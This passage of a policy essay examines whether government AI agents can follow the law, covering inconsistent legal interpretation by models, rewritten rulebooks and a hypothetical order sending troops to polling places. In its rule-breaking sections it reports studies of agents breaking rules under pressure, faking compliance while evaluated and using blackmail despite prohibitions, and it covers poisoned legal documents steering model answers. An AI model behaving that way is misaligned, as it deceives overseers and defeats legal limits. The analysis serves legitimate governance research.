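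The torture rule shows how such a large improvement is possible. A chatbot's pancake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it complied with the old wording. It clearly complies with the new wording because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the disagreement probably disappeared because the new rule requires less. He and colleagues themselves describe the difference between condemning something and merely not endorsing it as a shift in meaning, although most of their seven human reviewers did not think the chosen revisions changed the rules substantially.

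An official could revise a government AI's instructions in the same way, changing "protect voters from intimidation" to "do not intimidate voters". The models would agree more often on what the instruction means, but the AI would no longer have to do anything about armed men outside a polling place. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule still does what its author intended.

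### The same question in different words

Judges have begun asking chatbots what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, used ChatGPT in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models learn from so much ordinary English that they can predict how ordinary people use a word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that this reasoning assumes both that there is one correct answer and that a model can find it. According to the paper, critics have mostly attacked the second assumption.

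*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested Newsom's idea on 138 imaginary insurance claims. More than 1,300 Americans had already said whether they thought the policies covered the claims. The researchers put each claim to 15 models in nine wordings that should all have produced the same decision. Some wordings reversed "yes or no", and others asked whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered.

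Models reached the same decision under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer under every wording for only five of the 138 claims. For the other 133, a lawyer who could choose the wording could have got either answer from GPT-4. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping".

GPT-4's record looks better in some respects. On 120 of the 138 claims, it reached the same decision under seven or eight of the nine wordings, one of which was a double negative that confuses people too. With the best wording, and after the researchers calibrated its scores against the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83 per cent of claims, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". But it made some mistakes with high confidence. In one claim, a sculptor's bathtub cracked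 and leaked paint through her floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage as an escape of water from an "internal source", but only 17 per cent of people did.

These results are old, and most of the models were small. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, because Newsom's argument depends on how much text a model has seen. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested the stronger models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, though these are now outdated too. It asked them which side should win in 500 disputes drawn from real cases, using settings meant to remove randomness. A model sometimes named different winners when given exactly the same question twice.

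No one appears to have repeated either experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest update is *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers models that grade text rather than interpret law. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. The newest Gemini was the most consistent of the 16 models in the study's revised ranking, although an earlier version had claimed that the newest models were the least consistent. Results from one way of running a model did not carry over to another, so an agency would have to test the exact system it plans to use.

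Arguments can also change a model's answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models acted as advocates and others as judges. Some smaller judges were hard to persuade, apparently because they had trouble weighing the competing arguments. The larger ones seemed to resist because they had reached their own answer to the question. It is not clear that a government should want either kind of resistance. A model that no brief can sway gives more power to the people who trained it, although one that a good brief can sway favours whoever can afford the best brief.

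### When somebody changes the text

A government AI would normally look up the law rather than rely on memory, which should make its answers more accurate. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* how much that depends on who supplies the documents. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered 70.5 per cent correctly from memory and 97.5 per cent when given the right documents.

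The researchers then altered the documents by changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws, but they never stated the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that looked misleading. Gemini's score fell to 14 per cent, below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four options, which means the altered text was steering the model towards particular wrong answers.

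Llama 3.1 8B, which was much worse at using the genuine documents, still got 31.8 per cent right with the altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that stronger models can more easily justify a false authority, and argue that the weakness is more severe in law than in medicine. That was true of OpenAI's open models, but Gemini did almost as badly on altered medical texts as on altered legal ones, with 18.8 per cent.

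The study doesn't report how lawyers would do with the same altered documents, and many would probably be fooled too. But a lawyer can call a colleague or notice that a familiar statute looks odd. An agent that gets all its law from one database depends entirely on whoever maintains that database. That person could change the agent's conduct without amending a statute or retraining the model.

### A consistent answer can still be wrong

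Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same decision on all 138 insurance claims when asked the plain yes-or-no question. They were consistent in one sense, but that doesn't make them good interpreters. Consistency matters in law because two people in the same position should get the same decision, but it doesn't show that a model has read a rule correctly. Two models could each be consistent if one always read "armed enemies" to include drug cartels and the other never did.

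Agreement between different models does not prove that a reading is correct either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the marking rules were explicit, all of them agreed. Where the rules left a question of interpretation open, the examiners split between two internally consistent readings. Twenty-two of the 26 models graded according to the majority's reading or close to it. Only one came close to the other reading, and it did not follow that reading reliably.

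An official who polled those models would see overwhelming support for one side of a question on which qualified people disagreed. Choosing the model that best matches a panel of human experts wouldn't help, because that would favor the majority's reading. The minority examiner's view would drop out of the system even if she was right. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that legal doctrine could become more "centralized and brittle" as AI agents take over legal work. When human officials disagree about a rule, some people are treated unfairly, but the disagreement also leads to appeals that eventually settle what the rule means.

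If a model interprets rules consistently, whoever sets its interpretive method therefore gains power. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists that method among the design decisions for an AI that follows the law, along with which country's law applies and which areas of law to include. In the polling-place case, an official who wanted a wider reading of "armed enemies" could switch to a model that tends to read laws broadly. She could also add a sentence to the AI's instructions telling it to interpret security laws in light of their purpose. That sentence would sound like ordinary legal advice, and neither change would appear in the U.S. Code.

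Human judges choose their methods too, and critics often accuse them of picking whichever gives the result they want. But judges normally publish their reasons, and a higher court can reject them. Luxi He and colleagues point out that the methods developers use to train models on written principles have no comparable check. Publishing an AI's interpretive instructions, the exact model used and the wording of the questions put to it would at least let outsiders rerun a disputed decision and see whether a small change reversed it. It would not settle which method was right, a question lawyers were arguing about long before Hart and Fuller.

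### Obeying a rule under pressure

An AI can also understand a rule and break it anyway. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had 12 models act as purchasing assistants at a company and gave them a regulation to follow. Under identical conditions, the compliance rates of the most and least compliant models differed by 46 percentage points. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it more often when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command.

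All 12 models had large failures when a manager demanded a result or money was at stake. Neither standard test scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which ones would comply. The study therefore calls the choice of model "itself a governance decision".

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found a similar conflict between finishing a task and following the rules. Under a combination of pressures, including authority and urgency, GPT-4o completed 96.8 per cent of its tasks but had a compliance rate of only 38.5 per cent. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it checks every step an agent takes, whereas a test that looked only at finished work would have rated GPT-4o highly.

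These problems can appear even when nobody asks for anything illegal. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how often agents break European law while handling harmless requests, and concludes that current training does not make them legally reliable. It tests single actions, so it doesn't measure how agents behave over a long task.

Instructions can make AI models much more or less likely to follow the law. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), AI agents did commercial work in which they could use copyrighted material. When users told them to ignore legal constraints, models with published weights chose far more copyrighted material, while proprietary models changed less. Violations fell sharply in every model family when users told the agents to respect copyright. People given no instruction about copyright did about as well as the proprietary models, but people told to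 comply did better than any model.

One sentence of instruction helps a lot when an agency wants to obey the law, but agency leaders who want to break the law can delete that sentence. A law-following AI therefore has to obey the law even when the people who write its instructions don't want it to. On this evidence, proprietary models are better at this but not dependable.

A high score may also be misleading. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues risks "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while being evaluated but behaves differently once oversight weakens. The paper draws on experiments in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, and on others in which agents used blackmail despite explicit prohibitions. Those experiments used artificial situations,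 so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in government. Holding agents to law rather than ethics doesn't remove the problem, because they can fake obedience to either.

Hernandez Delgado also doubts that law is as separate from values as its supporters hope. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may look for a legal way to reach the result the law was meant to prevent. One that follows the spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. Fuller's memorial truck is a small example of the same problem.

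The paper recommends a benchmark that tests for changes in behaviour between settings, combined with monitoring and limits on what an agent can do after deployment. Such tests are easiest to build for clear crimes. Investigators know an agent has misbehaved if it forges a document whenever it thinks nobody is watching. But if it reads "armed enemies" more broadly in the field than it did in the laboratory, they first have to show that the broader reading is wrong, and the president's lawyers may have approved it.

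## How the official rulebooks are changed

Someone who wants a government AI to behave differently can change the document it interprets without changing its method of interpretation. How hard that is depends on where the rule is written. An agent may take its limits from a statute, a Pentagon directive, a White House memorandum or the document its developer used to train it. One official could delete a rule from the directive in an afternoon, but deleting the same rule from the statute would take an act of Congress.

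### One signature on Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Neither version needed a vote, a public consultation or a court's approval. The Pentagon said it made the update partly because it has to renew its directives periodically, about every ten years according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted much stricter limits, concluded that the revision did not radically change the policy.

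The directive's main safeguard is even easier to waive than to rewrite. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. In cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, the deputy secretary can waive both reviews if any one of four officials asks. The waiver covers only these senior reviews, and separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

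Breaking Defense quoted an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had ever needed the senior review, and reasoned that either no programme had met the criteria or every one that did had received a waiver. Officials also decide whether a weapon meets the criteria. A new version of an approved weapon needs a fresh review only if its algorithms, targets or missions "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved, so an official who sets a high bar for "substantially" may not need a waiver.

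Congress has added reporting duties but has not given itself the power to block changes. Since December 2023 the defence secretary has had to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The secretary must also report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The newest duty, added in December 2025, covers waivers, and each notice must give the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and how long it should last, according to text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. None of these duties applies when officials reinterpret the existing text.

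The 2023 version was still current in March 2026. On 5 June, Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it is not publicly clear whether Hegseth met it. The law requires him to notify the committees of a change, but not the public.

Other Pentagon rulebooks can change with even less notice. In April 2026 the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. The new edition describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the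 loop for critical decisions. Doctrine can't overrule Directive 3000.09, but it can influence how much human judgment officers consider appropriate. The duty to report changes to the directive doesn't cover changes to doctrine.

Some rules are so weak that a leader who dislikes them does not need to change them. The Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. When the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed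 out that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction". The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

### Memoranda that change with the president

The White House's AI rules have lasted a much shorter time than the first autonomous weapons directive, although each document needed only one signature.

| Rulebook | Signed by | Replaced by | Time in force |
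|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, November 2012 | Ashton Carter | Kathleen Hicks's version, January 2023 | 10 years 2 months |
| Budget office memo M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI, March 2024 | Shalanda Young, budget director | M-25-21, signed by Russell Vought, April 2025 | 12 months |
| Budget office memo M-24-18 on buying AI, September 2024 | Shalanda Young | M-25-22, signed by Russell Vought, April 2025 | 6 months |
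| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Joe Biden | NSPM-11, signed by Donald Trump, June 2026 | 19 months |

The White House published Biden's memorandum with a framework that listed uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid, such as removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The rescission took effect immediately, but he gave officials 90 days to write a new detailed policy and a classified annex. An AI agent that relied on the framework for its list of forbidden uses would therefore have lost that list before officials were required to write a new one.

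Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats Trump's memorandum as part of a turn towards caution, but the privacy group EPIC reached the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Although the budget office's memos were short-lived, much of their content carried over. Young required agencies to take extra precautions with AI that could affect people's safety or rights, and Vought kept many of those precautions for what he called "high-impact" AI. Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a precaution for a particular use. In a 2020 statute, Congress required the budget office to issue such guidance but left most of the content to the director.

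### The documents that developers train into models

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026, which it said was likely to change in important ways. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. It keeps dated versions online, so outsiders can compare them. Each company can amend its own document at any time, and neither has promised the public a fixed period of notice. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from its own models, but nobody outside the company can veto an amendment.

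Neither document necessarily describes the model a government uses. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 constitution that the document covered its mainline, general-access models and that some models trained for specialised uses did not fully fit it. Claude Gov, built for national security customers, may be one of them, since Anthropic said at its launch that it refused less often when handling classified material. OpenAI has offered agencies custom national security models on a limited basis.

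Amending either text does not change a model already in use. During training, the developer uses the document to write example answers or to score the model's own, then adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely. Those weights stay fixed once the model is deployed. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that the models it was selling did not yet fully reflect the document.

The developer can change the model's conduct by training it further and persuading the customer to install the new version. That may take months, and the customer can decline. In NSPM-11, Trump strengthened the customer's position by requiring the national security agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon could therefore spend years using a model trained on a constitution the developer has since replaced.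 This protects the military from a developer's sudden change of mind, but it would also delay the correction of a mistake.

The quicker method is to give the model new instructions, which it reads at the start of each task. An agency's administrator can do this in minutes without the developer's help. Training makes some behaviour resistant to instructions, though not reliably, as the copyright experiments showed. If Congress banned agencies from buying Americans' location data, an agent trained before the ban might keep treating the purchases as legal until someone added the statute to its instructions or to the database it consults.

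### From one signature to 38 states

The rulebooks can be ranked by how many people must agree to a change.

| Rulebook | Consent a change needs |
|---|---|
| A deployed agent's instructions | Whoever administers the agent |
| A developer's constitution or specification | The company, which must then retrain or re-instruct the model |
| A Pentagon directive or budget office memo | One official, whom the president can dismiss |
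| A presidential memorandum | The president |
| A contract | The agency and the supplier |
| A regulation | The agency, usually after public notice and comment |
| A statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
| A constitutional amendment | Normally two-thirds of both chambers, then 38 of the 50 states |

Military matters are exempt from the usual notice and comment on regulations, so for the Pentagon there is little middle ground between a contract and a statute. Senators Coons and Reed want to close that gap for autonomous weapons with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing these weapons into title 10 of the U.S. Code. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements by statute. Either bill would take away the deputy secretary's power to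 repeal its requirements, but a statute that allowed waivers for urgent military need would give much of that power back.

A constitutional amendment is much harder to make, and one on government AI is unlikely soon. Thirteen states can block an amendment by not ratifying it, and the 13 least populous held about 4 per cent of Americans at the 2020 census. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress sent it to the states.

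### Whether a legislature can bind the next one

Congress might want something between an ordinary statute and a constitutional amendment, such as a law on government AI that only a two-thirds vote could repeal. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules of its kind is called entrenchment.

The case for making a rule hard to repeal is that a party in power could otherwise remove it when it is most needed. Both parties might agree today to bar AI from sending soldiers to the polls, because neither knows which of them would benefit from the soldiers. But if one party later controls Congress and the White House and expects to lose the next election, it can repeal an ordinary ban a month before the vote. A rule that successors can't easily repeal also lets agencies and developers build systems around it without expecting to rebuild them after each election.

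Most American lawyers think Congress can't entrench a statute. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that an act limiting later parliaments does not bind them, and the Supreme Court applied the same principle to Congress as recently as 2012. In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that nothing in the Constitution's text or structure forbids entrenched statutes. They also pointed out that legislatures constrain their successors all the time. A Congress that borrows heavily, for example, leaves later ones with fewer choices, but hardly anyone thinks this makes borrowing unconstitutional. They concluded that people should judge entrenchment by its results, like any other policy tool.

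John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied that each Congress receives its full legislative power from the Constitution, so an earlier Congress can't reduce it. The comparison with debt is also weaker than it looks. An ordinary majority in Congress can deal with an inherited debt by raising taxes, cutting spending or borrowing more, but it can't repeal an entrenched AI statute.

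In 2003, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed a compromise called symmetric entrenchment, in which a rule should need a supermajority for repeal only if a comparable supermajority passed it. This would prevent a party with 51 senators from passing a rule that takes 67 votes to repeal. They did not think Congress could do this by statute, but the principle is useful for judging any entrenched rule.

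Some constitutions contain a few principles that no majority can amend. Under Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, no amendment may affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and government under law. The drafters had lived through March 1933, when the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself, with the two-thirds majority that the constitution then required.

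### Pressure on the words

An unamendable clause still has to be interpreted. In 1968 West Germany amended its constitution to let the state tap some people's phones without ever telling them, and to let a body chosen by parliament review the taps instead of a court. Opponents argued that this violated the principles in Article 79(3), which cannot be amended. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment, with three of the eight judges dissenting. The majority read Article 79(3) narrowly, holding that it prevented amendments from abandoning those principles but not from modifying them for good reasons.

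American child labour law went the same way without an unamendable clause. The Supreme Court struck down two federal laws against child labour, in 1918 and 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but only 28 states ever ratified it, short of the 36 then needed. In 1941 the Court reversed its earlier reading of Congress's power over trade between states, which made the amendment unnecessary. Most people are glad of the result, but a court decision had put into effect the substance of an amendment that too few states had ratified.

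Amending a rule is about equally hard whether the change is large or small, because the same people must agree. Reinterpreting a rule gets harder the further the new reading is from the ordinary meaning. Leaders will therefore tend to reinterpret rules for modest changes and amend them for large ones. If amending becomes harder, they will make more of the large changes by reinterpretation. Presidents stretched "relevant", "hostilities" and "invasion" because those words were in statutes, which they could not change alone. Trump did not have to stretch the wording of Biden's security memorandum, because he could withdraw it.

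A judge, an inspector general or a later lawyer can reject a stretched reading of a rule, but they have no reading to reject when a president lawfully withdraws a predecessor's memorandum. Being easy to amend therefore does not make a rule safer. The advantage of easy amendment is that the government can be honest about what it changed, but the public gets that honesty only if the government publishes the new text.

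Officials sometimes reinterpret even rules that are easy to amend. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 government white paper described the word "appropriate", which is key to Directive 3000.09's standard of human judgment, as "a flexible term". That flexibility may help explain how Carter's version survived two changes of party in the White House, since officials could adjust what the word required without amending the text. Officials must now report amendments and waivers to Congress within 30 days, but not new readings, which gives them another reason to reinterpret the directive rather than amend it. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a country's habit of amending its constitution predicts further amendments better than the formal difficulty of amendment does, so the link between ease of amendment and reinterpretation is only a tendency.

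Statutes and directives therefore need different protection. If Congress puts a limit on government AI into a statute, it should expect pressure on the wording and give disputes to an interpreter the president can't easily capture. If it leaves the limit in a directive, the choice of interpreter matters less than publishing each change and delaying when it takes effect, so that opponents have time to react.

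### Locking in a mistake or a faction's rules

The American founders entrenched one of their worst decisions. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause until then. In March 1861, Congress sent the states an amendment that would have permanently denied Congress the power to abolish slavery where it existed. Both chambers had passed the amendment with two-thirds majorities, but the Civil War began the next month and only a few states ratified it. A supermajority rule would not have stopped either provision, because enough of the people voting wanted it.

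A faction could use an AI rulebook in a similar way. A party that briefly controlled Congress and the White House might require every government agent to obey an interpreter it had chosen, and make the requirement very hard to repeal. It could describe this as protecting the rule of law from the next president. The plan would fail McGinnis and Rappaport's test if the party lacked a supermajority, but it would pass if enough frightened opponents voted for it after an attack.

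Honest mistakes are probably more common. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons. If Congress had copied the 2023 text into an entrenched statute, it would have copied that exclusion too, and a minority could now block its removal. Human officials also limit the harm from old mistakes by quietly dropping rules that no longer make sense. A law-following AI would keep applying an outdated rule as written, so a bad entrenched rule would do more damage when applied by AI agents than by human officials.

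Entrenchment is most justified for a few narrow prohibitions that both parties support before they know who will need them, such as a ban on AI moving troops to polling places. Definitions of weapons, data and AI systems belong in rules that Congress can revise by ordinary vote.

Training can also entrench a rule without any vote. If developers train an agent to refuse certain orders whatever it is later told, it will keep refusing after Congress has repealed the prohibition. But an official could persuade a more pliable agent to ignore a rule that is still in force. The agent would need a way to distinguish a real repeal from a false claim of one, such as a signed copy of the new statute from a source the president does not control, and someone would still have to tell it what the new statute means.

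## What a government AI could do when its interpreters disagree

An agent with a genuine, up-to-date copy of a statute can still get conflicting answers about what it means. In 2015 the surveillance court and the Second Circuit gave the NSA different answers about phone records. If NBC's account is right, a judge advocate and OLC gave Southern Command different answers about the boat strikes. Officials had to choose which answer to act on. An AI agent in their place would need a rule for choosing, and someone would have to write that rule before the disagreement arose.

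The agent could follow the executive branch's reading, use its own legal judgment, predict what a court would decide, refuse and refer the matter to people, or act only if several interpreters agree. The order to send soldiers to polling places is a hard test for all of these options because section 592 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for troops needed to repel "armed enemies" but does not specify who decides whether there are any.

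### How the order might arrive

In 2026 retired officers and Democratic politicians feared that Trump would give such an order around the November midterm elections. When a reporter asked him in May about sending the National Guard or immigration agents, he said he would do "anything necessary" to have honest elections, according to MTPR's *There's growing concern that Trump may deploy the National Guard* (2026). His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had already called the idea that he would use the military to suppress votes "categorically false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After quiet off-year elections, Democrats renew worries about Trump interfering* (2025). Just before the vote, a National Guard spokesperson said the armed forces had no plans to send federal troops to polling places, according to myportal.gr's *Εκλογές στις ΗΠΑ*, which cites CNN.

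Steven Lepper, the retired Air Force lawyer, told MTPR how an administration could build a pretext for invoking the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country. Trump had signed an order declaring antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. Lepper said disruption at polling places could then become a reason to invoke the Act. Homeland Security Newswire's *Boots Off Ballots* argues, however, that the Act would not override section 592, and that a declared emergency would most likely not satisfy the "armed enemies" test.

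Suppose a president orders soldiers to polling places in several cities, citing armed activists from a group he has labelled terrorist. The attorney general says the activists are "armed enemies of the United States". The commanding general's lawyer says they are criminal suspects whom the police should handle. No court has ruled, and the polls open the next morning.

### Following the executive's reading

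Under this option, the president or the attorney general decides whether there are armed enemies, and the AI sends the soldiers. The president both gives the order and declares it lawful, so section 592 restrains everyone in the government except him and the attorney general, whom he can dismiss.

A president would not need a good legal argument to direct an AI built to accept the executive's reading of the law. In September 2025 Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer allied with Trump, said on a podcast that a president gains power over elections when there is a threat to "national sovereignty", and that she thought the "porous" election system could establish such a threat. Election experts found no legal basis for this theory, according to KIOS's *How could Trump interfere in the midterms?* (2025). If the president adopted the theory, the AI would have to apply it.

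Having agents follow the official reading works much better when the president has no personal stake and agencies mainly need a single answer. Congress could therefore let agents do so on most questions, but not on those that affect elections or the president's own legal position.

### Using the AI's own judgment

An AI that read section 592 for itself might well side with the general's lawyer. The president would then have given an order without deciding whether it was lawful. He would still have some influence, because his subordinates supply the intelligence reports and the AI's instructions. They could also reword the question until they got the answer they wanted.

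The unorthodox conclusions that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about could threaten the stability of the legal order. When a law professor publishes a strange theory, other lawyers explain why it is wrong, but an AI that directs a whole army could act on the same theory before anyone had time to rebut it. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that some legal questions may have no correct answer, and that it is difficult to tell an honest attempt to read the law from a rationalisation.

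An agent that relies on its own judgment also has to know how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it should avoid every action it thinks may be illegal, partly because people can't always predict how a law will apply. If the agent refuses only flagrantly illegal orders, a leader needs only a plausible excuse to get an illegal order carried out. *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), describes a coup in which someone manufactures such an excuse. But if the agent refuses whenever it has a slight doubt, the government could lose the use of its agents each time a lawyer raises a plausible objection.

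Forethought also worries about loopholes. A head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI advisers could use them to search for arguments that persuade the military's AI, including some that human soldiers would never take seriously. Forethought thinks the obvious remedy, having the AI follow what a rule's drafters intended, would give those drafters far too much power, since they might have intentions that no other reader could find in the text.

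### Predicting a court

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to follow the decision it expects a court would make. In the polling-place case, the AI would rely on judges' view of whether there were armed enemies, but it would have to predict that view itself.

Their first objection is that many rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court. For example, judges have avoided deciding when a military operation counts as "hostilities", so an agent has few rulings on which to base a prediction. Prediction is better suited to the polling-place order, which MTPR expects would almost certainly face an immediate legal challenge.

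The agent would still have to know which court to predict. Common Dreams' *‘Affront to Democracy’* reports that on 8 October 2026 a commentator filmed what he said were National Guard troops in front of a ballot drop box in Washington. Section 592 doesn't mention drop boxes, but some legal experts argue that "any place" where an election is held includes them. A federal judge had already ruled the whole deployment in the city unlawful, but an appeals court had put that ruling on hold. The agent would have kept the troops off the street if it was predicting the trial judge, but might have left them there if it was predicting the appeals court.

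Federal judges face a similar problem when they apply state law to a question the state's courts haven't settled. They predict how the state's highest court would rule, which lawyers call an "Erie guess" after a 1938 case. By analogy, an AI would predict how the Supreme Court would rule.

O'Keefe and colleagues' second objection is that an accurate prediction may depend on corruption. A leader might bribe or threaten a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or pardon whoever carried out the order. These acts affect how a case ends, but they don't make the conduct legal. O'Keefe and colleagues again draw a comparison with federal judges, who may not base an Erie guess on the fact that the swing justice is easily bribed. They would put the same limit on an AI's predictions.

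That limit seems right, but it doesn't cover lawful influence. Suppose a president has filled the courts with judges who share his reading of "armed enemies". An honest prediction is that they will approve the order, even though nobody has taken a bribe. The AI could disregard those judges only by deciding for itself that their reading was wrong. The president could also end up deciding the question himself if judges defer to him. In the Alien Enemies Act case, Judge Ho thought courts should defer to a president who declares an invasion, and the AI might expect most judges to do the same about armed enemies.

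Forethought considers having a committee interpret the AI's rules and training the AI to predict the committee's answers. It warns that if the AI deferred completely, the committee itself could stage a coup. If a supreme court today baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would be unlikely to support it, but an army of AI systems trained to defer to the court might. Forethought prefers an AI that predicts what the members would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though it concedes that this is harder to define.

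### Refusing and referring the order to people

The AI could instead keep the soldiers where they are and ask a person to decide. For federal troops inside the United States, that might be the head of Northern Command, General Gregory Guillot. When senators asked him about such an order in March 2026, he replied that he "would look at it very closely" (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Fears grow that Trump could use military to influence the upcoming election*). He also said he didn't think troops should be "anywhere near polling places".

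Guillot would then decide whether there were armed enemies, and unlike the AI, he could go to prison for getting it wrong. But the president can replace him with someone more willing. If the AI refers the order to whoever gave it, it is only asking for confirmation. The referral has to go to somebody outside the chain of command that produced the order, preferably somebody the president can't dismiss. Referrals also have to be rare, because an official who received 300 a day would soon approve them without reading them.

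*AI 2027* goes further, suggesting that in genuinely ambiguous constitutional crises, military AI could either obey its best reading of the law or "simply default to sitting them out" and leave them to the human military. The suggestion is one sentence in a scenario ending that its authors say they aren't recommending as a plan. Sitting out is attractive because nobody would have to trust an AI to pick the rightful government.

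Inaction favours whoever can win without the AI's help. It would thwart a president who needs soldiers at the polls by morning, but help one who has lost an election and refuses to leave office, because the forces that might remove him would do nothing. Small groups have often taken power because nobody stopped them. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. If AI systems had replaced most of an army, a rule that they sit out every crisis would prevent them from resisting a coup. The few remaining human units would decide the outcome, and a plotter would know in advance which units to win over.

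Somebody also has to decide whether a crisis is ambiguous enough for the AI to stay out of it. A plotter whose opponents depended on military AI could deprive them of it by publicizing a weak legal claim widely enough to make the crisis seem ambiguous.

Forethought tentatively suggests a narrower kind of abstention, in which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens. At home, they could be used only against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, so only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. The question would then be who is a citizen, which is easier to answer than who is in the right. But people could still dispute who counts as a foreign invader. In March 2025, for example, Trump declared that a Venezuelan gang was invading the United States.

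Refusing the polling-place order until someone else decides is a good default. A false claim of armed enemies is probably much more likely than a real attack on a polling station, and local police could respond to violence in the meantime. An unlawful deployment could also do lasting harm before a court could act.

### Requiring several interpreters to agree

Forethought proposes that large groups of autonomous weapons follow an order only if several people approve it. Bigger changes in objective would need more approvals, and a court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. An alternative is to keep today's hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of weapons, so that a general could command thousands of weapons only through human subordinates.

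A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a rule. Suppose three interpreters judge every order independently, and each is wrong about 20 per cent of lawful orders and 20 per cent of unlawful ones. Suppose also that a captured interpreter approves every order.

| Rule | Unlawful orders approved, none captured | Unlawful orders approved, one captured | Lawful orders blocked, none captured |
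|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter decides | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 36% | 10.4% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 4% | 48.8% |

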